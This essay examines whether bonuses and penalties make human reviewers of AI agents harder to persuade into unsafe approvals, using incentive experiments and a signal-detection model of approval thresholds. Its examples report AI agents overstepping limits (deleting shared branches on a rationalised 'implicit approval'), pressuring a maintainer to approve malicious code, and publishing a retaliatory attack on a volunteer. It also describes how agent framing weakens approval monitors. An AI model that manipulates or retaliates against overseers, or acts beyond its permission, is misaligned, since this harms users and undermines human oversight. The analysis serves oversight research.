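# Do higher stakes make human overseers harder to persuade into unsafe approvals?

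## What counts as higher stakes and as resisting persuasion

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and milder. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on a computer with little human direction.

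Much of this oversight consists of deciding whether to approve requests. An agent asks whether it may run a command, or a team asks for sign-off before releasing a model to the public. Often the agent or a person argues for approval. Overseers may be harder to persuade into a bad approval if it could lose them money, get them sued or damage their reputation. Whether they are depends a good deal on what "higher stakes" and "resisting persuasion" mean, because each term covers several things, and one can occur without the others.

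A reviewer is a person whose approval an AI action or a deployment needs before it goes ahead. The user of a coding agent is often one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a session in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent could instead have stopped to ask for approval and given a reason. The article's example of a rationalisation an agent could produce is "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". The user would then have had to approve or reject the deletion while in the middle of other work.

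Deployment decisions are slower and involve more people. In spring 2025 OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to the model behind ChatGPT. Its automated evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old. But some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, found that it had made the model sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), withdrew it, and later described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI trusted its test results over the testers' impressions. OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone trying to deceive the company into approving the launch.

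Sometimes the persuader is trying to deceive the overseer. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, a model pressed the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused (*Incident Report*, 2026).

### Persuasion and advice

Persuasion is communication meant to move the reviewer towards a particular decision. Advice is a recommendation that need not be meant to steer anyone. It may simply be wrong, as when diagnostic software misses a haemorrhage and marks the scan as clear. When people follow an AI's wrong recommendation, researchers call it overreliance. Findings about bad advice apply only partly to persuasion, because a persuader can choose an argument that suits the reviewer, answer objections and try again.

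Anthropic's engineers built an automated checker to stand in for the human reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's justifications, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When the engineers put the agent's prose and tool outputs back in, the checker did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. Anthropic attributes this to both the longer transcript and the agent's framing. The finding concerns software, but a human reviewer usually sees the action and the argument on the same screen, without such a filter.

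An argument can also make someone doubt their position without stopping them from deciding correctly. Sinan Can Demir, a student who had publicly warned against the code in the AISI case, told Reuters (2026) that the counterarguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He consulted another AI model, which confirmed his suspicions, and he kept his position. A researcher who asked him halfway through how sure he was might have recorded successful persuasion, while one who looked only at his actions would have recorded none. For a reviewer, the decision is what matters, though a drop in confidence may show how close the reviewer came to deciding differently.

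### Kinds of stakes

Stakes are what the reviewer personally gains or loses by the decision. Money is the easiest kind to study because an experimenter can promise a bonus or deduct a fine within the hour. Liability (a lawsuit, a disciplinary hearing or a lost licence) tends to come late, and only if somebody traces the damage back to the approval. Reputation falls somewhere between the two and depends on who sees the decision.

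This section uses "consequences" to mean harm to other people, as distinct from the reviewer's personal stakes. A reviewer's decision can have grave consequences even when the reviewer has almost no personal stake in it. For example, volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. A volunteer who let malicious code through could harm a very large number of people without losing any salary. Some volunteers do care intensely about consequences. But a manager deciding whether to attach a bonus or a penalty to the job is asking about stakes, and evidence that people take more care when others might get hurt does not settle that question.

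Some stakes push overseers towards approval, and raising those stakes could make an unsafe approval more likely. One of those matplotlib volunteers recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he closed an AI agent's code request as a matter of routine, and the agent then published an attack on his character. His reputation was now at stake, which put pressure on him to approve. Users of coding agents face a milder pressure every day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these users have their own goals to reach while overseeing the agent, so each refusal delays their own work. Companies can face similar pressure. Holden Karnofsky helped to design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the company's conduct to the dangerous capabilities of its models. He later said that the policy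 had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

A reviewer may respond differently to a possible gain than to a possible loss of the same size. It also matters whether the money depends on each decision or on a whole session. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests in a shift and receives 50 dollars if no unsafe approval is discovered. If one request in 200 is dangerous, approving a single request unread risks at most 25 cents on average, which may be less than the time needed to read it is worth. And if the reviewer learns at noon that the bonus is lost, it no longer gives them a reason to be careful in the afternoon.

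Finally, the person who bears the stakes may not control the outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. As long as leaders can overrule the group's refusals, penalties for its members do not make the leaders more careful.

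### Sensitivity and approval threshold

A request is either safe or unsafe, and the reviewer either approves or refuses it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Request is safe** | Correct approval: the work goes on | False rejection: useful work stops or waits |
| **Request is unsafe** | Unsafe approval: the harm can happen | Correct refusal: the reviewer prevents the harm |

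Two properties of a reviewer determine how often each outcome occurs: sensitivity and the approval threshold. Sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is how well the reviewer tells safe requests from unsafe ones, regardless of how readily they approve requests in general. If each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, d′ is the difference between the average impression from unsafe requests and the average from safe ones, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds apart. The approval threshold is how strong the signs of danger must be before the reviewer refuses, so a stricter reviewer refuses on weaker signs.

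The phrase "harder to persuade" doesn't distinguish good judgment from blanket refusal. A reviewer who refuses everything never makes an unsafe approval but is useless, since automatic rejection would do the same job for less. In its most demanding form, oversight as Gaube and colleagues describe it requires people to intervene on erroneous outputs and trust the system where it works well. Useful resistance therefore means fewer unsafe approvals under pressure without a matching rise in false rejections.

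Anthropic's automated checker has a quick first stage, which the engineers told to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. On its own, the quick stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages running, the checker blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions but let through 17% of the dangerous ones. The usual formula for d′ gives about 2.9 for the quick stage and 3.6 for the pair, so the full system seems to tell safe from unsafe rather better while setting a laxer threshold. These values are rough because the dangerous set held only 52 actions. Anyone who counted only unsafe approvals would conclude that the second stage had made the checker worse. The same count can make a human reviewer's judgment look worse or better than it is.

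### How stakes might change a decision

Suppose that an employer introduces a stiff penalty for unsafe approvals and that unsafe approvals then fall. Several quite different things could have happened.

The reviewer may have put in more effort, such as looking up which branches the command would delete or asking a colleague. If there is a sign of danger to find, effort raises sensitivity and makes both kinds of error rarer. Extra effort doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the sign. Scrutiny does vary between kinds of request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its requests for permission to run a particular action. That gap is a poor measure of effort, however, because people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety.

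A stricter threshold would also reduce unsafe approvals, but it takes no effort and doesn't make the reviewer better at recognizing danger. The reviewer refuses more requests of every kind, so false rejections rise too. This may be the right response, because the best threshold depends on how common unsafe requests are and on how much harm each kind of error does.

People who monitor for rare events tend to miss more of them as a session goes on, a decline in attention that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar "approval fatigue" in people who answer one agent prompt after another. Higher stakes might prevent this decline, keeping a reviewer as alert at the fiftieth prompt as at the first, without improving how well they review the first.

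Higher stakes might also change how a reviewer evaluates an argument. A reviewer with money at stake may check what "implicitly approved" refers to and find that it refers to nothing. But close reading helps only if the flaw is visible. A false argument with plausible details could persuade an attentive reader more than one who skims. A reviewer who would profit from approval also has a reason to find the argument for it convincing.

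A reviewer who expects to be blamed if a decision goes wrong may also choose the option that is easiest to defend afterwards, which is not always the one most likely to be right. Refusing can be easy to defend, but so can following an approved tool's recommendation or passing the question to someone more senior.

### What a direct test would need

To find out whether higher stakes make reviewers harder to persuade, researchers would have to assign the stakes at random, because people in high-stakes jobs differ from others in training, temperament and the requests they receive. Each request would need a known right answer, and a person or system would have to argue for the wrong one. Researchers would have to count false rejections as well as unsafe approvals. Otherwise, they could mistake a reviewer who had only become stricter for one who had become better at telling safe requests from unsafe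 ones.

Such an experiment should also include reviewers who see the same requests with no persuader. For example, persuasion might raise the rate of unsafe approvals from 30% to 50% at low stakes and from 20% to 40% at high stakes. The high-stakes reviewers would approve fewer unsafe requests with or without a persuader, but persuasion would add 20 percentage points at both levels of stakes. Higher stakes would have made reviewers more careful or stricter, but not noticeably harder to persuade. The persuader should also argue for some safe requests, because otherwise reviewers could learn to treat any message urging approval as a sign that the request is unsafe.

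No published experiment appears to have varied the size of a reviewer's stakes while a live AI argued for an unsafe approval. Most related studies lack at least one of these elements. In one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because the sample is large and the right answer is clear, the result is good evidence against relying on permission prompts. But nobody argued for the command, approving it could do no damage, and Anthropic reports no bonus or penalty that depended on the choice, so the experiment cannot show how personal stakes would have affected refusals.

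Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have scored about as well. If the testers refused harmless prompts 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, far below the automated checker's, but the 3% comes from different people doing different work. Without the testers' own refusal rate for harmless prompts, the fall from 17% to 5% could mean either that they stopped noticing danger or that they became more willing to approve whatever came up. By contrast, in experiments that pay people for accurate judgements, the researchers set the stakes and can score every answer, but usually nobody argues with the participant.

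## Whether larger rewards make judgements more accurate

The simplest way higher stakes could prevent unsafe approvals is by making reviewers try harder and so judge more accurately. Economists have long used this idea to dismiss laboratory findings of irrational behaviour. In 1986 the behavioural economist Richard Thaler summarised their argument as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and added that this was an empirical question. Researchers can test it by varying the reward for correct answers.

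### A month's income for a right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of large bonuses on 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford bonuses that were large relative to students' incomes. Every student first answered two questions for no bonus, and only then learned that they could earn money on two further questions of a different kind. The researchers randomly assigned each session either a standard laboratory bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or a bonus of 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

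The questions tested for four well-known types of error. Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging a single case. Anchoring means shifting an estimate towards an irrelevant number. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule holds, and they often overlook a card that could expose a violation. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The base-rate and Wason problems each had an abstract and a more familiar version, making six tasks in all.

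The money made the students try harder, at least as measured by time. They spent 39% longer on a question at very high pay than at standard pay, but almost the same time at standard pay as at no pay. Accuracy hardly improved. The table omits anchoring, which has a different measure of error. The table's last column gives the top of the 95% confidence interval, which is the largest gain plausible given the data.

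| Task | Extra time at very high pay | Right answers at standard pay | Change at very high pay (percentage points) | Largest plausible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 35% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, familiar | 52% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Wason, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Wason, familiar | 28% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the gain on the CRT is statistically significant. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%. Any gain on the abstract problems must have been tiny, but a gain as large as the one on the CRT remains possible for the familiar versions.

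Anchoring is the closest thing in this experiment to an outside influence on judgement. The anchor was a number the students generated from their own phone number and year of birth, so they could see that it was irrelevant. Each extra point in the anchor still moved their estimates by 0.49 points at standard pay and 0.51 points at very high pay.

These results would have surprised most specialists. Enke and colleagues gave 68 forecasters (45 researchers and 23 Harvard students) the results for unpaid questions and asked them to predict the rest. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% from no pay to standard pay and by another 25% from standard to very high pay. More than half of their predictions fell outside the confidence interval around the true figure, and nine in ten of those were too high.

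### Why trying harder does not supply a method

One of the base-rate questions concerns mammography. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

It helps to picture 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and eight of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 9.6%, or about 95, also test positive. That makes 103 positive tests, of which eight come from women with cancer, so the answer is 8/103, or about 7.8%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum in one line:

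P(cancer given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Someone who ignores the base rate answers 80%. Suppose a student does this, then rereads the question with 13,000 shillings at stake. The 80% in the question is the share of cancers the test catches, so rereading seems to confirm the answer. The student hasn't thought to count the healthy women who test positive, and can reread the question many times without thinking of it.

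In one CRT puzzle, by comparison, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. Anyone who adds up the prices discovers the mistake, and every student in the sample knew how to do that. Here the large bonus seems to have led students to do this check when they would otherwise have skipped it.

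Enke and colleagues interpret their results similarly. They think many of these problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than hard work, and note that an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering it correctly, though this is only a correlation. They also suggest that the students may have been too sure of their answers to see much reason to look for better ones, however much a correct answer would pay. Average confidence was 6.2 on a scale up to 7 for both the CRT and the Wason tasks.

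Rewording the problems improved accuracy far more than a hundredfold rise in pay did. The familiar version of the mammography question gives the numbers as counts of women and adds a diagram. At standard pay, it more than doubled the share of right answers on base rates. The familiar version of the Wason task, which is about checking the ages of drinkers in a bar, tripled the share of right answers. Some of the gain on the Wason task may come from a skill at spotting rule-breakers that doesn't carry over to other work.

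A reviewer of AI actions faces the mammography problem whenever an automated monitor flags a request. If one request in 100 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 80% of dangerous requests and 9.6% of safe ones, then a flagged request has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. A reviewer who thinks the chance is 80% will refuse many safe requests. This mistake leads to false rejections rather than unsafe approvals, and the Nairobi results give little reason to think that a larger bonus for accuracy would correct it.

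### Where effort pays

The Nairobi experiment is consistent with earlier research. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that compared no, low and high pay for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, though higher pay often made people's answers vary less. When pay did help, the gain tended to come from paying something rather than nothing, and multiplying an existing payment by two, four or twenty seldom added much. Camerer and Hogarth counted results without pooling them statistically, and they chose many of the studies because they already knew them, so their review is better evidence about when pay helps than about how much it helps.

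They explain the pattern by comparing thinking to production. Effort is the labour, and what a person knows how to do (rules of thumb, formulas, practised skills) is "cognitive capital". Each task requires certain kinds of capital, and more effort improves performance only if the person has them.

In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, which Camerer and Hogarth describe, the effect of pay depended on the task. Participants studied 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a firm. Some were then paid for each control they remembered, and they worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. Those paid per control recalled 12.0 on average without prompts, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. When participants only had to pick out the controls from a list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. Persistence helps people search their memory, but it helps less with recognising items on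 a list because they either look familiar or don't.

Higher pay also does little for accuracy when a task is very easy or very hard. In one memory task, people already got 88% right for low pay, and higher pay made them work harder without improving their scores. In a notoriously hard bidding problem, real money made the bids more varied but no better.

Camerer and Hogarth also summarise a broader review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, who found that pay often improved detection work such as spotting typing errors. They found weaker evidence of gains in judgement and essentially none in problem-solving. Approving an agent's commands involves all three. For example, noticing that a command touches the wrong folder is detection, while working out what an unfamiliar script will do is problem-solving. A bonus could therefore help a reviewer catch careless mistakes but not subtle ones.

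Small payments do seem to reduce some reasoning errors. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, cites work by Charness and colleagues on the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Far fewer people made the error when they were paid small amounts for right answers than in the original, unpaid studies. These were separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed. But the result fits the account of labour and capital, because a person who stops to think can see that a woman cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

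A laboratory session lasts about an hour, but people build useful skills over days or years, and Camerer and Hogarth think that incentives surely matter over that longer span. A reviewer whose income depends for years on good decisions may learn to read scripts they couldn't understand at first. The Nairobi students had no such opportunity. The experiments therefore show how a reward can affect people's use of the skills they already have, but not how far it would lead them to learn new ones.

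### Rewards that make performance worse

Sometimes extra effort leads people to abandon a good method. In another experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from grades which students had won honours. They supplied a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those paid ten cents per correct answer tended to use their own judgement instead and got 63%. The difference is small, but people mostly used the formula even without pay, so payment had little room to improve their accuracy.

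Harsh scoring can have a similar effect on people who are still learning. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) reports five experiments on a decision that people learned by repetition. It examines the effects of incentives together with "exactingness", meaning how heavily the scoring punishes departures from the best decision. According to Camerer and Hogarth's summary, incentives led people who faced stiff penalties for inaccurate forecasts to experiment more, which lowered their overall performance. One plausible reason is that harsh scoring makes a nearly correct rule look like a failure, so the learner gives it up. New reviewers who face a large fine for every slip might also change their habits too often.

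Very large rewards may also cause choking, in which people try harder but do worse. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) offered low, moderate and very high rewards for tasks such as memorising sequences, fitting pieces into frames and throwing darts. Gneezy, who also worked on the Nairobi study, reports that very high rewards could make performance worse. Psychologists have two main explanations. People under pressure may start to monitor movements or steps they normally carry out automatically, or they may become too agitated to concentrate.

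Later evidence is mixed. Gneezy cites a 2014 study by Aarts and colleagues in which the mere promise of a bonus could impair cognitive control, roughly the ability to keep one's mind on a goal. In Nairobi, however, a bonus of more than a month's income caused no significant decline on any task. This doesn't quite rule out choking, because scores on the two abstract problems were slightly lower at very high pay, and the confidence intervals include losses of roughly 9 points on base rates and 13 on the Wason task. The students were also under little time pressure, with up to 100 minutes for a session of about an hour. If agitation and lost concentration cause choking, it should be a greater concern when a reviewer has seconds to stop an agent than when a committee has a week to read a deployment report.

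### What small and imaginary stakes can tell us

Few researchers can offer a month's income as a reward, so most pay a few dollars or ask people to imagine the stakes. It is unclear how far the results of such studies apply to a reviewer who might lose a licence. Gneezy argues that real money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, so imaginary stakes may be enough when a researcher wants to know only whether something helps or hurts. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) supports this. The paper matched imaginary scenarios to five field studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The scenarios were a rough guide to the direction of the real effects but a poor guide to their size.

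Raising real stakes may increase caution much more than raising imaginary ones. Gneezy describes an experiment by Holt and Laury (2002) in which people chose between safer and riskier gambles. Multiplying real prizes by 20, 50 and 90 made people choose much more cautiously, while multiplying imaginary prizes hardly changed their choices. If approving a request is anything like taking a gamble, studies with imaginary penalties will understate how much real ones raise a reviewer's threshold for approval.

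Imagined high stakes can predict behaviour at real high stakes better than small real payments do. Gneezy and colleagues found this in a 2025 study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which people's choices tend to contradict the standard theory of rational choice. In another study, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) asked people questions from an IQ test. Those who received a small payment did worse than those who received none, while larger payments worked better. A researcher who tested reviewers with a small bonus might therefore conclude that stakes do harm when a large one would have helped.

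Participants may also not believe that imaginary stakes are imaginary. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* reports a study of 299 people in which many who read standard instructions for imaginary payments still expected real money. Only a blunt statement that the money was not real corrected this. If people expect to be paid in both the real and imaginary conditions, similar behaviour in the two is weak evidence that real stakes make no difference.

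Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, raises a different objection, and it matters most for the study of persuasion. Researchers often find that average behaviour is the same with real and imaginary stakes and conclude that stakes don't matter. But many experiments aim to measure the effect of some intervention, and stakes can alter that effect without altering the average. Let D be 1 for people who receive the intervention and 0 for the rest, and let S be 1 for imaginary stakes and 0 for real ones. Fitzgerald writes the outcome as

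Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error

If a share p of people receive the intervention, switching to imaginary stakes changes the average outcome by β₂ + pβ₃ and the effect of the intervention by β₃. The first change can be zero even when the second is large.

Even if reviewers approved the same average share of unsafe requests with real stakes as with imaginary ones, this would not show that persuasion works equally well in both cases. Suppose that the influence is a warning banner instead of a persuader, and that half of the reviewers see it above each request. With imaginary stakes, reviewers approve 40% of unsafe requests without the banner and 20% with it. With real stakes, they approve 30% either way. The average is 30% at both levels of stakes, but the banner halves unsafe approvals when the stakes are imaginary and has no effect when they are real.

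Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments to see whether this happens in practice. In one, people decided how much of five euros to pass to a stranger. They passed about nine percentage points more when the stakes were imaginary. Imaginary stakes also shifted the effect of describing the choice as giving rather than taking by a similar amount in the opposite direction, though that estimate is imprecise. In another, the anchoring task from Nairobi, students' estimates were about six points higher without pay than with standard pay, perhaps partly because the unpaid questions always came first. The effect of the irrelevant number on their estimates barely differed. Fitzgerald's 2024 working paper of the same title puts the difference at 0.019, with a standard error of 0.074. Since the effect was about 0.5, standard pay could have weakened it by up to a third without the change showing clearly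 in these data.

### What a reward can buy from a reviewer

These experiments suggest that rewards make judgements more accurate only when people already have a way to find the answer and aren't using it. A user who approves a command to clean up old branches may know how to list the branches it would delete, and a bonus or penalty can give them a reason to take a minute to do so. The same user may have no idea how to recognise a script that secretly copies passwords to an outside server. A larger bonus would probably make them look at the script for longer, but it would do little to help them tell it from a safe one.

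An employer can find out whether reviewers don't know how to do a check or are neglecting it by teaching it to some of them and not to others. Camerer and colleagues ran a similar test with a bargaining game that players solve by reasoning backwards from the last round. Players who received a short lesson behaved differently from those who didn't, which showed that the untaught players hadn't been neglecting the method but didn't know it.

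## How penalties and rare dangers affect approval and attention

Even when a penalty can't make a reviewer more accurate, it can make them stricter. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that d′ comes from, has a formula for how strict they should be, given how bad each kind of error is for them and how common unsafe requests are.

### The best threshold for a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has looked at a request and has some impression of how dangerous it is. Approving it will cost them something if it is unsafe, perhaps a fine. Refusing it will cost them something if it is safe, perhaps a delay to their own work. To keep their expected costs as low as possible, they should refuse when

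chance it is unsafe × cost of an unsafe approval > chance it is safe × cost of a false rejection

Let p be the share of all requests that are unsafe. Before the reviewer looks at a request, the odds that it is unsafe are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, looking at it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often unsafe requests make this impression than safe ones do. Putting the new odds into the inequality and rearranging gives a simple rule. The reviewer should refuse when

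likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of an unsafe approval)

The right-hand side, K, is large when unsafe requests are rare, so the reviewer should wait for strong signs of danger before refusing. A heavier penalty for unsafe approvals makes K smaller.

Working out error rates takes one more assumption. The usual one is that impressions of danger follow two bell curves (normal distributions) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe requests and on d′ for unsafe ones. A request that makes an impression x then has a likelihood ratio of exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to K and taking logarithms gives the point at which the reviewer should start refusing:

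cut-off = d′/2 + ln(K)/d′

The reviewer refuses every request that looks more dangerous than the cut-off, so a lower cut-off means a stricter reviewer.

### What a tenfold penalty does

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and sees one unsafe request in every 100, and an unsafe approval is 20 times as bad for them as a false rejection. K is then 99/20, or 4.95, and the cut-off is 0.75 + 1.60/1.5, or about 1.82. This reviewer approves 62% of unsafe requests and refuses 3.5% of safe ones. A careful reviewer would still do this, because with dangers this rare and a penalty this small, being stricter would lose them more through false rejections than it saved in penalties.

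The table shows what happens if the penalty rises tenfold, if the reviewer becomes better at recognising danger, or if a persuader makes unsafe requests look safer. The persuader reduces d′ to 0.5, and the reviewer, who doesn't realise this, keeps the same cut-off.

| Situation | d′ | Cost of unsafe approval ÷ cost of false rejection | Cut-off | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
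| Starting point | 1.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 62% | 3.5% |
| Tenfold penalty | 1.5 | 200 | 0.28 | 11% | 39% |
| Better recognition | 2.0 | 20 | 1.80 | 42% | 3.6% |
| Better recognition and tenfold penalty | 2.0 | 200 | 0.65 | 9% | 26% |
| Persuader, starting penalty | 0.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Persuader, tenfold penalty | 0.5 | 200 | 0.28 | 41% | 39% |

The tenfold penalty cuts the share of unsafe requests approved from 62% to 11%, but the reviewer now refuses 39% of safe requests and is no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the penalty prevents about 51 unsafe approvals and causes about 3,500 extra false rejections, nearly 70 for each unsafe approval prevented. That may be worthwhile if an unsafe approval could wipe a company's customer database, but not if it could only delete a scratch file. Raising d′, the reviewer's ability to distinguish safe from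 unsafe requests, to 2.0 at the original penalty would prevent about 20 unsafe approvals and add only about a dozen false rejections.

A heavier penalty also makes it more worthwhile to look harder. Suppose a false rejection wastes ten minutes of the reviewer's time, and some check would raise their d′ from 1.5 to 2.0. The check saves them the equivalent of about 24 seconds per request at the lower penalty and about 106 seconds at the tenfold penalty. If the check takes a minute, it is worth doing only at the higher penalty. If no such check exists, or the reviewer doesn't know of it, the heavier penalty can only make them stricter.

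The persuader raises unsafe approvals by about 28 percentage points at the lower penalty and about 30 at the higher one, so the higher penalty has not made this reviewer harder to persuade. Strictness still gives some protection, because the strict reviewer approves fewer unsafe requests with a persuader than the lax one does without. But that protection comes from refusing so many requests, and the persuader undoes more than half of it.

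A reviewer who realised how well the persuader could disguise danger would choose a different cut-off, but it would not be much use at either penalty to anyone who wants the reviewer to exercise judgement. At the higher penalty, the best cut-off would refuse 88% of safe requests and reduce unsafe approvals to about 5%. At the lower penalty, the reviewer would do best to approve nearly everything, because they could no longer recognise danger well enough to make refusals worthwhile.

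The formula uses the reviewer's expected cost, which may be much smaller than the penalty in their contract. If only one in ten unsafe approvals is discovered, a penalty of 200 has the same effect as a certain penalty of 20. The formula also describes the best a reviewer could do for themselves, but real reviewers seldom know p or either cost precisely. Experiments on searching for rare objects show how closely people follow it.

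### Rare targets

Psychologists have found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. Airport screeners and radiologists both search for rare targets, since luggage almost never contains weapons and most scans show no tumours. In North America, about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

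Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in visual search with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, participants' miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, although the targets were no harder to see, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other laboratory studies of untrained people have found miss rates of 40% or more when at most one image in ten contains a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are extreme figures from particular studies, and some of the missed items may have been hard to spot at any prevalence. An experiment in a working breast-screening clinic provides stronger evidence that experts are susceptible.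 Specialists there missed many more tumours when tumours were rare than when they were common.

Much of the effect seems to be a change of threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which rarity reduced both correct detections and false alarms, as the formula predicts when p falls. But rarity also reduces effort. People decide faster that nothing is there, and eye-tracking shows that they look at fewer objects in each image. Habit may contribute too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a "motor response bias", in which people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they sometimes do so too soon.

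For a reviewer of AI actions, the equivalent is pressing the approve key. The formula predicts that if the share of unsafe requests in the worked example fell from one in 100 to one in 1,000 and nothing else changed, the reviewer would do best to approve 97% of the unsafe requests, up from 62%. If the penalty stays the same as agents become safer, reviewers therefore have less reason to refuse the few dangerous requests that remain.

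### Whether rewards make up for rarity

The formula also implies that if danger becomes ten times rarer, an employer can restore the old threshold by making the penalty for unsafe approvals about ten times as large. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona tested this idea in *Homo economicus in visual search* (2009). They asked people to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it appeared and what people gained or lost by finding or missing it. People were more likely to miss the object when it was rare, but higher rewards for finding it restored detection. A model that assumes people maximise their expected reward accurately predicted their behaviour under every combination of rarity and reward, and people learned the best strategy quickly.

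Earlier studies had found that people responded too weakly to rewards. The three researchers thought this was because those studies had taken the rewards at face value, when people may not feel that a ten-dollar prize is worth ten times as much as a one-dollar prize. If they are right, an employer might have to raise a penalty more than tenfold to offset a tenfold fall in danger.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for any of three targets under a time limit, with 36 participants in each experiment. In one experiment the rarer targets earned more points, and in another all three earned the same. When the rare targets earned more, people responded to them faster and missed fewer of them, but rarity influenced performance more than reward did. The points only bought entries in a £25 lottery,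 so the experiment doesn't show what a large reward would have done. Hadjipanayi and colleagues note that two other groups tried to offset rarity with rewards and got results that contradict those of Navalpakkam and colleagues.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task itself, such as forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was to insert bursts of images in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain probably came from a stricter threshold. (This is one reason to consider seeded test requests, which have known right answers and make danger seem less rare.)

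A reward that restores the threshold can help, because an observer who has stopped expecting danger will miss things they are able to see. But the experiments mostly used targets that people could recognise once they looked at them. A reviewer may read a script written to seem harmless and still not recognise the danger, and one who becomes stricter towards all scripts will refuse many ordinary ones.

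### Attention over a long session

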